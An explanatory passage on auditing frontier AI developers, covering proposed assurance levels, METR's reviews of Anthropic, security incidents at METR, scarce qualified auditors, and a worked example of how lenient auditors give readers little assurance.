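The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants a similar scale for AI. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

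Existing checks are far from the top of that scale. METR wrote in 2025 that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game a review, and in 2026 it still relied largely on records that Anthropic supplied. The AEF-1 standard, which METR (2025) mentions in a progress report, sets conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

### Leaks, scarce experts and false comfort

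Giving outsiders access creates new targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. One answer is to keep the evidence on the developer's own systems. Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as its internal risk team, as 春夏冬 also reports. The evaluators can still leak what they learn, as the developer's own employees can.

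Qualified checkers are also scarce. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one of several risks in a risk report. At that rate, examining four risks at each of six developers once a year would take about 13 full-time people. Donors could easily afford 13 salaries, but the work requires people who understand how leading companies train models, and those companies want to hire the same people. Compulsory audits could attract more people to the profession, or they could attract more firms that are willing to approve anything.

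The most serious objection is that an auditor's approval can make people trust a bad figure more. Suppose that 20 of every 100 safety reports are unsound, and that auditors approve 95% of the sound reports and 60% of the unsound ones. They approve 76 sound reports and 12 unsound ones, so about 14% of the approved reports are unsound, compared with 20% before the audit. If auditors approved only 10% of the unsound reports, the share would fall to under 3%. Readers therefore learn very little from the approval of an auditor who rarely rejects anything.

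Supporters of audits reply that checkers should publish their rejections, the limits of their access and as much evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the checkers too. METR has done some of this, for example by publishing its criticism of Anthropic's February report. Readers have more reason to trust METR's favourable findings because it also publishes unfavourable ones.
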